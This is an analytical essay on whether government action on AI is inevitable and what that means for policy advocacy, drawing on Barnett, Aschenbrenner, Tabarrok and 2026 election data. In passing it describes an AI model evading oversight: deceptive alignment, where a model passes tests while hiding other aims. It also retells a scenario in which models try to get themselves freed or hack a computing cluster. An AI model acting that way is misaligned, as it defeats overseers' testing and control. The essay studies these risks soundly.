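# Is government intervention in AI inevitable, and what follows for shaping policy now?

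## What does it mean to say that governments will act on AI anyway?

Some writers on artificial intelligence policy hold that governments will act on advanced AI whatever campaigners do. They conclude that people who want AI to go well should work on shaping what governments do, and spend much less effort on getting them to act. The view matters because a person with a few working years to give, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to divide that time or money between campaigning for governments to take AI seriously and the slower work of drafting and correcting the rules.

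Generic advocacy means trying to make governments act on AI, or act more strongly, without promoting a particular design. Content work means trying to change a policy's text and how officials carry it out. Whittlestone makes nearly the same distinction in Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. One approach is to raise political interest in AI safety through better arguments to decision-makers or the public. The other is to take the level of interest as fixed and look for proposals that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving goals governments already have. Whittlestone is writing about governments that care too little, whereas the inevitability argument assumes that governments will care a great deal. Whittlestone's second approach and the inevitability argument still both lead to content work, because on both views advocates can't do much to change the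 level of interest.

A bill in the US House of Representatives shows how much campaigning for a law can differ from working on its content. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline that would make the same clause a minimum standard, so more protective state laws would survive. Either version would satisfy a campaign for "a federal AI law", but the difference between them is most of what matters to someone working on the law's content.

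Real campaigns mix calls for action with calls for a particular design. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection", which puts action ahead of design. But the same post also backs mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do, which is a design, though not a detailed one. A fair test of which a campaigner puts first is whether they would count any strong law as a win.

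People in the field disagree about how to split effort between generic advocacy and content work. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of a think tank that presses policymakers on AI risk, cites an estimate that US AI governance has 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. The essay proposes something closer to parity, or perhaps three advocates for each researcher. The categories "researcher" and "advocate" only roughly match content work and generic advocacy, since some researchers never work on a live policy and some advocates work on the wording of specific clauses.

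### What counts as intervention

For the argument to work, "intervention" must mean any deliberate government act that changes how people build, release or use advanced AI, including acts that promote AI or block other rules.

The mildest kind of government action is a voluntary arrangement, in which companies make commitments to a government and face no legal penalty for breaking them. President Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design one. Under that arrangement, developers could give the government access to certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Governments can also make binding rules, which they can enforce by law. One example is Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law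 that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

Governments also intervene through spending and trade law. Subsidies and procurement change what companies build by paying for it. In July 2025, the US defense department awarded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a $200 million contract to prototype frontier AI for national security, according to DW. Export controls restrict who abroad may buy or use a technology. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

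State control means that a government directs or owns the development of AI, by contract, compulsion or nationalisation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened compulsion on 24 February 2026, when he told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to obtain its technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026). *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, describes the dispute as ending with the department designating the company a supply-chain risk. Both Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have expressed interest in the government taking equity stakes in AI companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI*, 2026). A small stake without much say over decisions would be a weak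 form of control at most.

The last kind is preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a White House order of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's AI policy. The order can't strike down a state law by itself. It directs the task force to look for legal grounds for a challenge, and the president's advisers to draft a statute for Congress that would preempt such laws.

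### Three claims under one word

The claim that government intervention in AI is inevitable can mean at least three things. It can mean that governments will intervene in some way, that they will adopt binding safety rules, or that a government will take control of AI development. Binding safety rules are enforceable requirements intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI.

Governments can intervene in AI without making binding safety rules. The June 2026 order changes how companies release frontier models, but its third section expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. The December 2025 order is also an intervention, and its purpose is to remove rules. A government could issue many such orders without requiring any safety measures from AI developers. Because this definition of intervention is so wide, the first claim,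 that governments will act on AI anyway, is very likely to be true but gives a safety campaigner very little information.

Governments can also impose binding safety rules without taking control of AI companies. They can inspect private companies, fine them and refuse permission to release a model. Military importance doesn't necessarily lead to state control. Tabarrok, in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, points out that armed forces depend on explosives, steel, computing and the internet, yet the government is only a customer for them, and often not the largest.

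State control of AI could come without safety rules, so the three claims are not successive steps. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), suggests one way this could happen. It argues that the Defense Production Act may allow the executive to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government monopolised the necessary computing power, nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, and it would not need to nationalise any company. Whether the project worked safely would then depend on its managers.

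People who call government action on AI inevitable can mean different things. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable and doubts that regulation would be up to the task, so his forecast could come true in a country with no binding safety rules. Others expect growing public concern to bring safety rules without a special push, which could happen with every laboratory still in private hands. Hearings, summits and executive orders are good evidence that governments will do something about AI, but readers can easily mistake them for a promise to make it safe.

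### Likely, by when, and without whom

Even when the action is specified, "governments will probably do it" is ambiguous because it gives no date. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing from after the November midterm elections, finds bipartisan interest in AI bills but says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Someone could reasonably think a US frontier-safety law very likely by 2036 but no more than 50% likely by 2028. If the dangerous systems arrive between those dates, the estimate for 2036 offers little reassurance. Aschenbrenner similarly treats the government project he predicts as certain but its date as open.

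Neither a probability nor a probability with a date says what advocates contribute. For that, one needs the counterfactual effect: the difference an effort makes compared with what would have happened without it. For an action A by a date T, it is

effect = P(A by T, with the effort) − P(A by T, without the effort).

Some invented numbers for a binding safety rule by a fixed date show why a high probability is not enough.

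| Situation | Chance if present advocates continue | Chance if they stop | Counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured either way | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Likely because of advocates | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Unlikely either way | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

In the situation in the middle row, a forecaster might report a 90% chance of government action and make the natural mistake of advising the advocates to move on to something else. The 90% assumes that they keep working, and if they leave, the chance falls to 40%. Most forecasts of government action also assume that present advocates will continue, so they can't by themselves show that the advocates are unnecessary. Showing that requires a forecast that action is likely even if present advocates stopped.

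The bottom row matters as well, because showing that advocacy has little effect doesn't show that governments are certain to act. In *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, published in Tech Policy Press, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubted that advocacy had much raised the chance of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028. Part of his reason was that medium-sized harms from AI should raise awareness anyway, which fits the top row. He also cited a well-funded opposition and political damage to leading figures and institutions, which fits the bottom row.

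If advocates stopped today, their earlier work would still have left behind policy drafts, sympathetic legislators and voters who have heard the warnings. Stopping now could therefore have little effect, even if governments would never have acted without that earlier work. A single donor also doesn't control the whole movement, and needs to know how much one more campaigner adds. That may be close to nothing in a crowded field and a good deal in an empty one. The quality of the resulting policy matters too, and weighing it against the chance of getting any policy requires a fuller model.

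### The argument in four premises

With those distinctions in place, the case for content work runs as follows.

1. Governments will act on advanced AI regardless of what present advocates do.
2. What they will do is still open.
3. Early decisions last.
4. Outsiders can predictably improve those decisions.

Therefore content work now is worth more than generic advocacy.

Premise 1 fails if government attention depends on people who keep supplying it. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that political will does not rise on its own, because a crisis is partly constructed. On this account, an accident moves officials only if they already believe that such an event would mean danger, recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. Without people to prepare officials in this way, the same accident might change nothing. The premise also fails, in the sense a safety campaigner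 cares about, if governments act on a misunderstanding. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* warns that officials may fail to grasp the problem entirely and treat AI as a normal technology that regulation should not stifle. Such officials would still intervene, perhaps energetically, to speed AI up.

Premise 2 fails if industry lobbying, existing legal powers or the habits of security agencies push every draft towards the same result, because better drafting would then be wasted. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks security-led AI policy could either leave frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or political appointees, or divide power between agencies, Congress and outside bodies. Premise 2 requires choices like this to still be open when someone starts working on a policy's content.

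It is also in tension with premise 1, because the more exactly someone predicts what governments will do anyway, the less remains to shape. "They will do something" is compatible with any outcome, including preemption that blocks safety rules, so it gives no reason to stop campaigning for such rules. "They will require rigorous safety tests of every frontier model" would give a reason to stop, but it would also settle much of what work on the rules' content was supposed to address. The argument needs a prediction between these two, that governments will adopt binding rules but the terms are still open, and its defenders should say which prediction they have in mind.

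Early decisions would not last if later governments repealed them or stopped enforcing them, or if the technology outgrew them within a few years. The belief that they will last usually rests on path dependence, in which an early choice makes it harder to change course later, as when companies and agencies build their routines around a rule and then defend it. If early rules are short-lived, there is little to gain from shaping them, and it may be better to wait for the decisions that will last. Premise 3 can also undermine premise 1. A lasting preemption statute would make later state safety rules less likely, so anyone who strongly believes that early decisions last should be slower to call safety rules inevitable.

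Premise 4 requires knowing which changes are improvements and being able to get them adopted. The same essay on political will reports the policy writer Dean Ball's view that a bias to action locks in bad policy. If nobody can yet tell a good rule from a bad one, outsiders will lock in mistakes about as often as improvements, and premise 3 implies that those mistakes will be more harmful. As for getting changes adopted, Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that policymakers have much less use than before for a neutral expert who explains the technology. They already have opinions, he argues, and anyone who wants to change a policy needs allies and political capital. This is a problem for the argument, because allies and political capital are a large part of what generic advocacy builds.

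Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. They give reasons to think that content work adds something and that pushing for action as such adds little. Showing that one is *worth more* also requires comparing what each costs and how many capable people already do it. Premise 1 also has a gap. Generic advocacy includes pressing governments to act more strongly, and a government that is certain to act may still act weakly unless somebody pushes. The premise counts against that kind of campaigning only if it means that governments will act about as strongly without the advocates as with them, which is much harder to establish than that they will act.

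## Will public concern bring safety rules without a push?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in detail that governments will act on advanced AI regardless of what current advocates do. He expected governments to adopt binding safety rules, then make them stricter and broader as AI systems spread and people grew more afraid of losing control of those systems.

### What Barnett argued

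Barnett argued against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Many writers on AI catastrophe assume that society will miss the danger until too late, or see it and do very little, unless a small community of people worried about AI risk does something drastic. He thought that writers seldom state this assumption but that it shapes their plans. Someone who believes that nobody else will respond has to treat every part of the problem as neglected.

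In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He meant that no event will make everyone know, and know that others know, that the time to act has come, so that nobody looks foolish for acting. Leading scientists, he wrote, had in effect said they would not be convinced until they could see how to build such a system with their own tools, no longer found their daily work difficult, and had met an AI whose intelligence still felt magical to them. Yudkowsky thought there would never be a moment before the end when people could look around and agree that it was time to act.

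Barnett connected this to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose system becomes smart enough to rewrite itself, leaving the public nothing to react to until it is over. Barnett thought this scenario, read literally, had become very unlikely by 2023. A commenter objected that the basement stood for how few insights the builders would need, not for the size of the industry. That may well be the better reading of Yudkowsky, but it barely weakens Barnett's argument, which depends only on the public noticing AI well before it becomes uncontrollable.

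In 2022, AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a scenario in which AI systems cause a string of alarming incidents in plain view. Someone uses a model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another model tries to found a cult that will free it, and a medical model hacks a large computing cluster. People worry for a few days and then forget, as they forgot oil spills and cryptocurrency scams. Stefan Schubert, who had earlier coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the expectation that people will fail to respond to such dangers, replied that the comparison fails. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them expect a wave of others, but that harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them more.

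Events in 2026 give Schubert some support, because legislators did not forget recent breaches involving AI agents within a few days. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity, especially after those breaches, and members of both parties have proposed letting victims sue the companies that develop or operate such agents.

Barnett's own evidence was the attention AI received in 2023. He listed President Biden's executive order, the British government's AI safety summit, a hearing in Congress, heavy press coverage, an open letter asking for a pause, and a statement on extinction risk that many top AI scientists signed. All of this came while AI was still relatively harmless and had barely touched the economy. He gave three reasons to expect the response to grow:

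1. People think ahead, and they often rely on well-informed experts.
2. AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate failures and study them.
3. Not being killed by AI is a natural thing for people to care about.

He also gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model inside a simulation, question it after altering its internal weights, or check its answers with a separate lie detector. He raised the range to 75–94% if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, arrives before 2035. He posted a version of the prediction on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts.

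Barnett concluded that people worried about AI risk should favour nuanced messages and cautious, expert-guided policymaking over blanket public advocacy. He worried more about hasty rules than about having no rules, and cited a 1998 US copyright law as an example of legislators getting a new technology wrong.

### Rules that a deceptive model could pass

Barnett chose deception for his forecast because it is where sceptics most expect regulators to fail. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect governments to adopt any system of tests robust to deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during testing and pursues other aims when it can get away with them. Barnett replied with his first two reasons, that officials would listen to experts and that the evidence would grow because researchers can deliberately build misaligned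 models and show how hard they are to catch.

This is plausible, but the forecast can't confirm it. Barnett asked only for sensible requirements and said he was not calling any of the methods foolproof. A government could adopt rules in 2032 that satisfy his prediction but that a deceptive model can pass. One commenter had bet "yes" on the Manifold question while thinking that deceptive alignment would likely remain mostly unsolved in 2035. It seems sensible to believe both, and anyone who does will find little reassurance in a "yes" result.

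Commenters raised other ways in which rules could arrive and still miss the main danger. A government might pass a mostly sensible law but leave a huge gap for openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. Some thought that only a moratorium would be enough, and it worried them that one was not being considered at the British summit. Barnett saw no strong evidence for that view, but he thought governments might not, by default, solve the problem of future AI systems' values drifting slowly over the long term.

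Dangerous systems could also arrive before the 2035 deadline. If transformative AI does come before then, Barnett's range leaves a 6–25% chance that the United States has no such rules by 2035. Someone who thinks transformative AI without such rules could be fatal may reasonably decide to spend a career working on the problem.

A further problem with his second reason is that people react to the parts of AI they can see. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin describe data centres as one of the only tangible signs of AI development. Residents can see a data centre go up and read their electricity bills, but they can't see a model give the right answers in a safety test for the wrong reasons. Visible progress may therefore produce much concern about something other than deception.

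### How much voters care

Polls about AI measure support and salience. Support is whether people favour a policy when asked. Salience is how much they care about it compared with other issues, and whether it affects their vote. Politicians can safely ignore a policy with 75% support if it doesn't affect how anyone votes.

Limits on data centres have broad support. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76% of voters in the NBC News exit poll at the November 2026 midterms said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The figure was 75% in an August survey by the news site Heatmap, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and 72% in a poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans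 were also opposed, but still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

Estimates of how many voters see AI data centres as an important issue range from 3% to 56%, depending on the question. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters called them the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election, 42% of registered voters called limiting the construction of AI data centres very important or the most important issue (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). In the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which add up to the widely quoted 56%.

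These numbers are compatible because the October question made people choose one issue, while the others let them call as many things important as they liked. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten voters in exit polls by the research firm SSRS called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. By comparison, an issue at 56% looks serious but secondary.

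It is also somewhat unclear what the 56% refers to. Lau and colleagues describe it as concern about "AI and data centers" and conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Reason, like Nazzaro and Frazin, says the question was about data centres. If that is more accurate, the poll is good evidence of attitudes to data centres but much weaker evidence of demand for rules on what AI models can do.

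It is harder to tell whether data centres decided many votes. Democrats who campaigned hard against them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, struggled to turn their money into wins. But Democrats won almost everywhere. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, and Adam Kovacevich of the tech policy group Chamber of Progress told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting". Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. According to Reason, this may be because candidates in both parties had turned against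 data centres, so the issue no longer set anyone apart. That could be true, but it could also be an after-the-fact defence of the theory that data centres decided votes.

Barnett anticipated part of this. In a 2023 reply to a commenter's forecasts about public opinion, he said that fewer than 10% of Americans might call AI the most important issue in 2028 without the rules being weak or badly designed. He has a point, since legislatures pass plenty of technical law that few voters think about. But the reply is hard to reconcile with his third reason. If strong rules arrive while voters are focused on other issues, they will be mainly the result of work by officials, companies and organised groups, including AI safety advocates, rather than public concern.

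### What the data-centre votes were about

The local ballot measures of 2026 are better evidence than the polls, because voters were deciding something. Voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 data centre measures decided by 13 November (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Other published totals differ, mostly because they cover different periods. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts six of the 47 votes before 3 November and 41 on the day. In September, Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, had listed only 38 for the year, in a list that did not yet include Maine, New Jersey or North Dakota. The New Republic's early count was "at least 33" defeats for data centres out of 41. Reason wrote the day after the election that the industry had lost all but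 two, and two days later Bonatesta, with a fuller tally, reported all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

Crowell & Moring's statement that voters "passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers" overstates the number of restrictions enacted, although the votes did go almost entirely against data centres. By Bonatesta's breakdown, on 3 November voters passed 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 measures were non-binding.

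They objected mainly to data centres' local effects. The most common measure capped electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, out of concern for the grid and household rates, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Others dealt with building size, loss of farmland, tax incentives or residents' say in approvals. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, The New Republic reports. Reason identifies electricity prices as voters' main worry. CBS News polling earlier in the year found that people feared for the environment and local resources, although more expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

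None of the types of measure Bonatesta lists sets rules for how developers test models or when they release them. A ban in one Ohio town may only move the building to another town, and it does nothing to detect deception.

Still, electricity doesn't explain all of the opposition to data centres. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good, which is most voters, oppose a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI and rising energy prices. His group wants action on AI, so he has an interest in reading the results that way. The CBS finding also doesn't show which attitude came first, because people who hate a nearby data centre may come to dislike AI as a result.

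Anger about data centres can help elect politicians with wider aims. Crowell & Moring note that William Lawrence, a newly elected representative from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. This is encouraging for Barnett, but Lawrence deliberately joined two issues that most of the ballot measures kept separate.

### From concern to law

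Texas shows that public pressure can greatly change a politician's position, though little may change in practice at first. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the epicentre of AI development. In 2026, after opinion had turned, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then checked and found that the state was still issuing some, Nazzaro and Frazin report, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system only after that. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called his move a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

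Washington's first move after the election also concerned energy. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. Rules for frontier models face other obstacles. House Democrats had discussed a select panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Voters can't settle such disputes over which committee writes the bill, even if they make Congress want to act on AI.

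A Financial Times columnist argued in April 2026, according to a summary by AI Directory, that most countries are unlikely to regulate AI mainly for safety in the near term, so a few laboratories will keep making the biggest decisions. The United States had passed no major federal AI law. Most people used AI as a consumer product and gave little thought to its wider effects. Outsiders could not easily judge AI systems because companies kept the code secret and even the builders did not fully understand how the systems worked. The columnist expected most near-term action to come from the EU's AI Act and from company policies.

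The midterms weakened the columnist's claim about public pressure, since voters who gave little thought to AI's effects would not have opposed data centres in 46 of 47 contests. But those votes were about power and water, so they have little bearing on the columnist's main claim, which was about regulation for safety. The columnist also compared AI with smoking and carbon dioxide emissions, where people knew about the harm long before governments made strong rules. This comparison weakens Barnett's first reason, because expert knowledge did not bring quick action in those cases. It doesn't refute him, since he gave governments until 2035. He and the columnist could both be right if safety rules are scarce for the next few years and common by the mid-2030s.

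### Who did the pushing?

Barnett's advice about advocacy depends on what caused the attention to AI in 2023. He thought the timing strongly suggested that progress in language models had prompted it, rather than any special push from effective altruists, members of a movement to do the most good they can, many of whom work on AI risk. Some commenters disagreed, saying that people worried about catastrophic AI risk deserved much of the credit.

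Two items on Barnett's own list, an open letter calling for a pause and a public statement about extinction, are advocacy, which supports the commenters' view. They probably would have had a much smaller audience without the new chatbots, but the chatbots alone might have led to hearings about copyright and cheating in schools. We can't tell the two explanations apart by timing, because advocates tend to speak up when people are ready to listen.

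In the comment threads, one commenter pointed out that the Manifold question is about what will happen, not what would happen if people worried about AI risk stayed out of it. Barnett answered that predicting the second was "relatively valueless", since those people would almost certainly intervene. That is a good answer for someone who only wants to know the future. But someone deciding whether to campaign needs to know how much difference campaigning would make, and Barnett's 60–90% estimate doesn't measure that.

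His better defence, which he gave to commenters, was that governments made the policies of 2023 while AI still had a tiny impact on the world. He said his claim was that the rules would tighten as AI became a larger part of life. He also said that he supported the people working to make policies well targeted, and was mainly criticising public advocacy.

Data centres are a fair test of that defence, and they support it reasonably well. Reason describes them as practically a non-issue in 2025. A year later, as construction reached more communities, voters in ten states were restricting them. But in most places someone had to force the vote. By September, citizens' petitions accounted for 31 of the 38 measures on Byrne's list. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents handed in 425 signatures for each of two referendums on financing data centres, McCauley reports. They had a local grievance and a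 legal way to put it to a vote. People who want the federal government to test frontier models for deception have no national referendum to petition for, so they have to persuade Congress.

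## Will national security bring state control?

National security could lead governments to act on AI even without pressure from voters. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI laboratory, argued that AI will matter so much in war that the US government will take charge of developing it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, could produce new weapons so quickly that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks the existing US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He finds it absurd that a government that understood this would leave building superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up, so he expects the US government to have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

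Most officials did not see things this way in 2024, and he didn't claim they did. He expected scientists, executives and officials to come to agree slowly as the systems improved, partly because of frightening demonstrations, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself. He also thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories could be the trigger. He believed no private company could protect its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, against a full Chinese espionage effort.

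He seems to have been right about the security problem. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below level three of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level is probably enough to stop criminals but not a capable state. However, the former national security officials who spoke to the newspaper wanted the government to demand more of the companies and share classified threat assessments with them, which is much less than a takeover.

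Aschenbrenner adds that elected governments, not chief executives, should command anything this powerful, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year when the situation changes every week. These are reasons the country would *need* a government project. He insists his main claim is a prediction, but a need leads to a project only if the officials in charge recognise it and choose that remedy.

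### Covid and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner supports the prediction with two cases in which the US government moved slowly and then very fast. In one, the Covid pandemic, almost nobody in power took the virus seriously in late February 2020, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated a sum equal to more than 10% of GDP.

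The government took longer to act on the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent the president a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, and the government formed a committee on uranium that did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

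Covid is good evidence that a government can respond late and on an enormous scale. It is weaker evidence for state control, because the response Aschenbrenner describes consisted of closures and spending. The prospect of an atomic bomb did lead to a government project, but this doesn't clearly support the view that governments act regardless of what advocates do. Szilard advocated for the project, and we can't tell from the history when the United States would have started without him or the British report.

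The United States could lose two years on the bomb and still succeed. But if superintelligence follows within a year or so of the first clear warnings, a government that moves as slowly as it did in 1939–1941 will act too late. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this, since he thinks a government that stepped in only at the very end would make things far more chaotic.

He also thinks the project could take many forms. The government might nationalise the laboratories outright, but he expects something smoother. The defence department could deal with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the laboratories, cloud companies and government could form a joint venture, with the laboratories agreeing more or less "voluntarily" to merge. He expects Congress to be involved because of the cost.

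The looser forms make the forecast easier to satisfy. A Boeing-style relationship might mean that officials direct what gets built, which is state control, or only that the Pentagon is an important customer, which was already true of Anthropic in 2025. It is easier to test his more specific prediction that a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site and a trillion-dollar computing cluster will be built at record speed.

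Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable but says it may not be good. He isn't confident that a government would run it competently, and he thinks hardly anyone has worked out who should command it or what should check them. One of his few suggestions is that the Senate should confirm its key officials. He dismisses almost all other politicking over AI governance as a sideshow. This is an extreme version of the case for content work, and it depends on his forecast being right. If the project never happens, people who took his advice will have designed checks for an institution that doesn't exist and neglected the rules for private laboratories.

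### A bomb, or electricity?

In his reply, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises. He grants that spending on AI will grow enormously, that this will produce artificial general intelligence, and that armed forces will depend on it. But he objects that similar premises were true of electricity, steel and computing, which stayed mostly private.

He explains this by pointing to how governments keep military secrets. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with plenty of both still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. A government can therefore guard the last few steps of production and leave the earlier ones open. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments directly oversee so much of their production.

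Whether national security brings state control depends mainly on how much work it takes to turn a general-purpose model into something an army can use. Tabarrok thought it takes a lot. He cited Aschenbrenner's own figures, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of a set of real software problems, while Devin, a product that adds tools to a model, solved 14–23%. If AI is an input that users have to combine with their own tools and secrets, the Pentagon can protect its secrets without owning the AI lab. He conceded that governments would fight hard to keep everyone else from using a single system that could do anything on command.

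A commenter who worked at an AI start-up replied that the extra tools are easy to build, since a few engineers there had made good ones in a few months, and that it is much harder to make advanced chips and assemble a cluster that costs something like $100 billion. On this view, the important similarity between AI and the bomb is that both have a choke point, which electricity lacked. The difficult step in making a bomb is enriching uranium, which outsiders can monitor, so a government that wants to stop a rival concentrates on that step. US controls on chip exports suggest that Washington already sees AI this way.

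This is the best reply to Tabarrok, but it doesn't fully support Aschenbrenner's conclusion. It explains why a government would want to control chips and clusters and prevent the theft of model weights. Export controls and security rules might do that without the government directing the research.

Other commenters argued about whether a government could take control in time. One thought that by the time an AI system alarmed officials enough to act, it might be too late to contain, because many people would already have the necessary chips and know-how. Control becomes more plausible if AI that can do many ordinary jobs comes several years before AI that can do AI research, and if the second kind needs far more computing power. Governments would then have time to take control of the large computing clusters. Another commenter doubted that officials would stand aside in any case, since they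 could go to the laboratory and propose working together.

Events since 2024 have weakened Tabarrok's reasoning more than his conclusion. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because it can find software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a laboratory that withholds a model for this reason has already conceded the main premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports the consulting firm Booz Allen's claim that one analyst with an early version of Mythos reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. If that is typical, turning the model into a serious cyber capability takes little work. Even so, the government has responded mainly by using Mythos. The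 Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency used it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### Control in pieces

In 2024, Deric Cheng, an AI governance researcher, and his co-authors expected national security concerns to steadily deepen the US government's involvement in AI laboratories, but thought a single takeover modelled on the Manhattan Project unlikely. They called this process soft nationalisation. They expected officials to combine measures that give the government partial control, add stronger ones as their concerns grew, and nationalise a company outright only as a last resort.

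They listed thirteen sets of instruments, most of which run from mild to severe.

| Instrument | A mild version | A severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Laboratories share data on usage and incidents | Government staff sit permanently inside the laboratory |
| Management | Laboratories consult official advisers | Officials appoint directors or executives |
| Joint projects | A one-off contract | Laboratory teams merge into a federal agency |
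| Limits on development | Developers report very large training runs | The government licenses or bans them |
| Limits on customers | Developers disclose major customers | A government agency becomes the only distributor |
| Limits on use | Developers report how customers use models | Officials decide every permitted use |
| Computing power | Companies report chips and clusters | The state allocates or owns the clusters |
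| Staff | Key researchers need security clearances | The government hires and assigns them |
| Research | Officials classify some findings | The government owns the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Laboratories report breaches | Officials dictate digital and physical security |
| Containment | Developers test models in isolation | A federal agency holds an off switch |
| Shareholding | A minority stake, perhaps with a veto | A full buyout |
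| Profits and tax | Rules against moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

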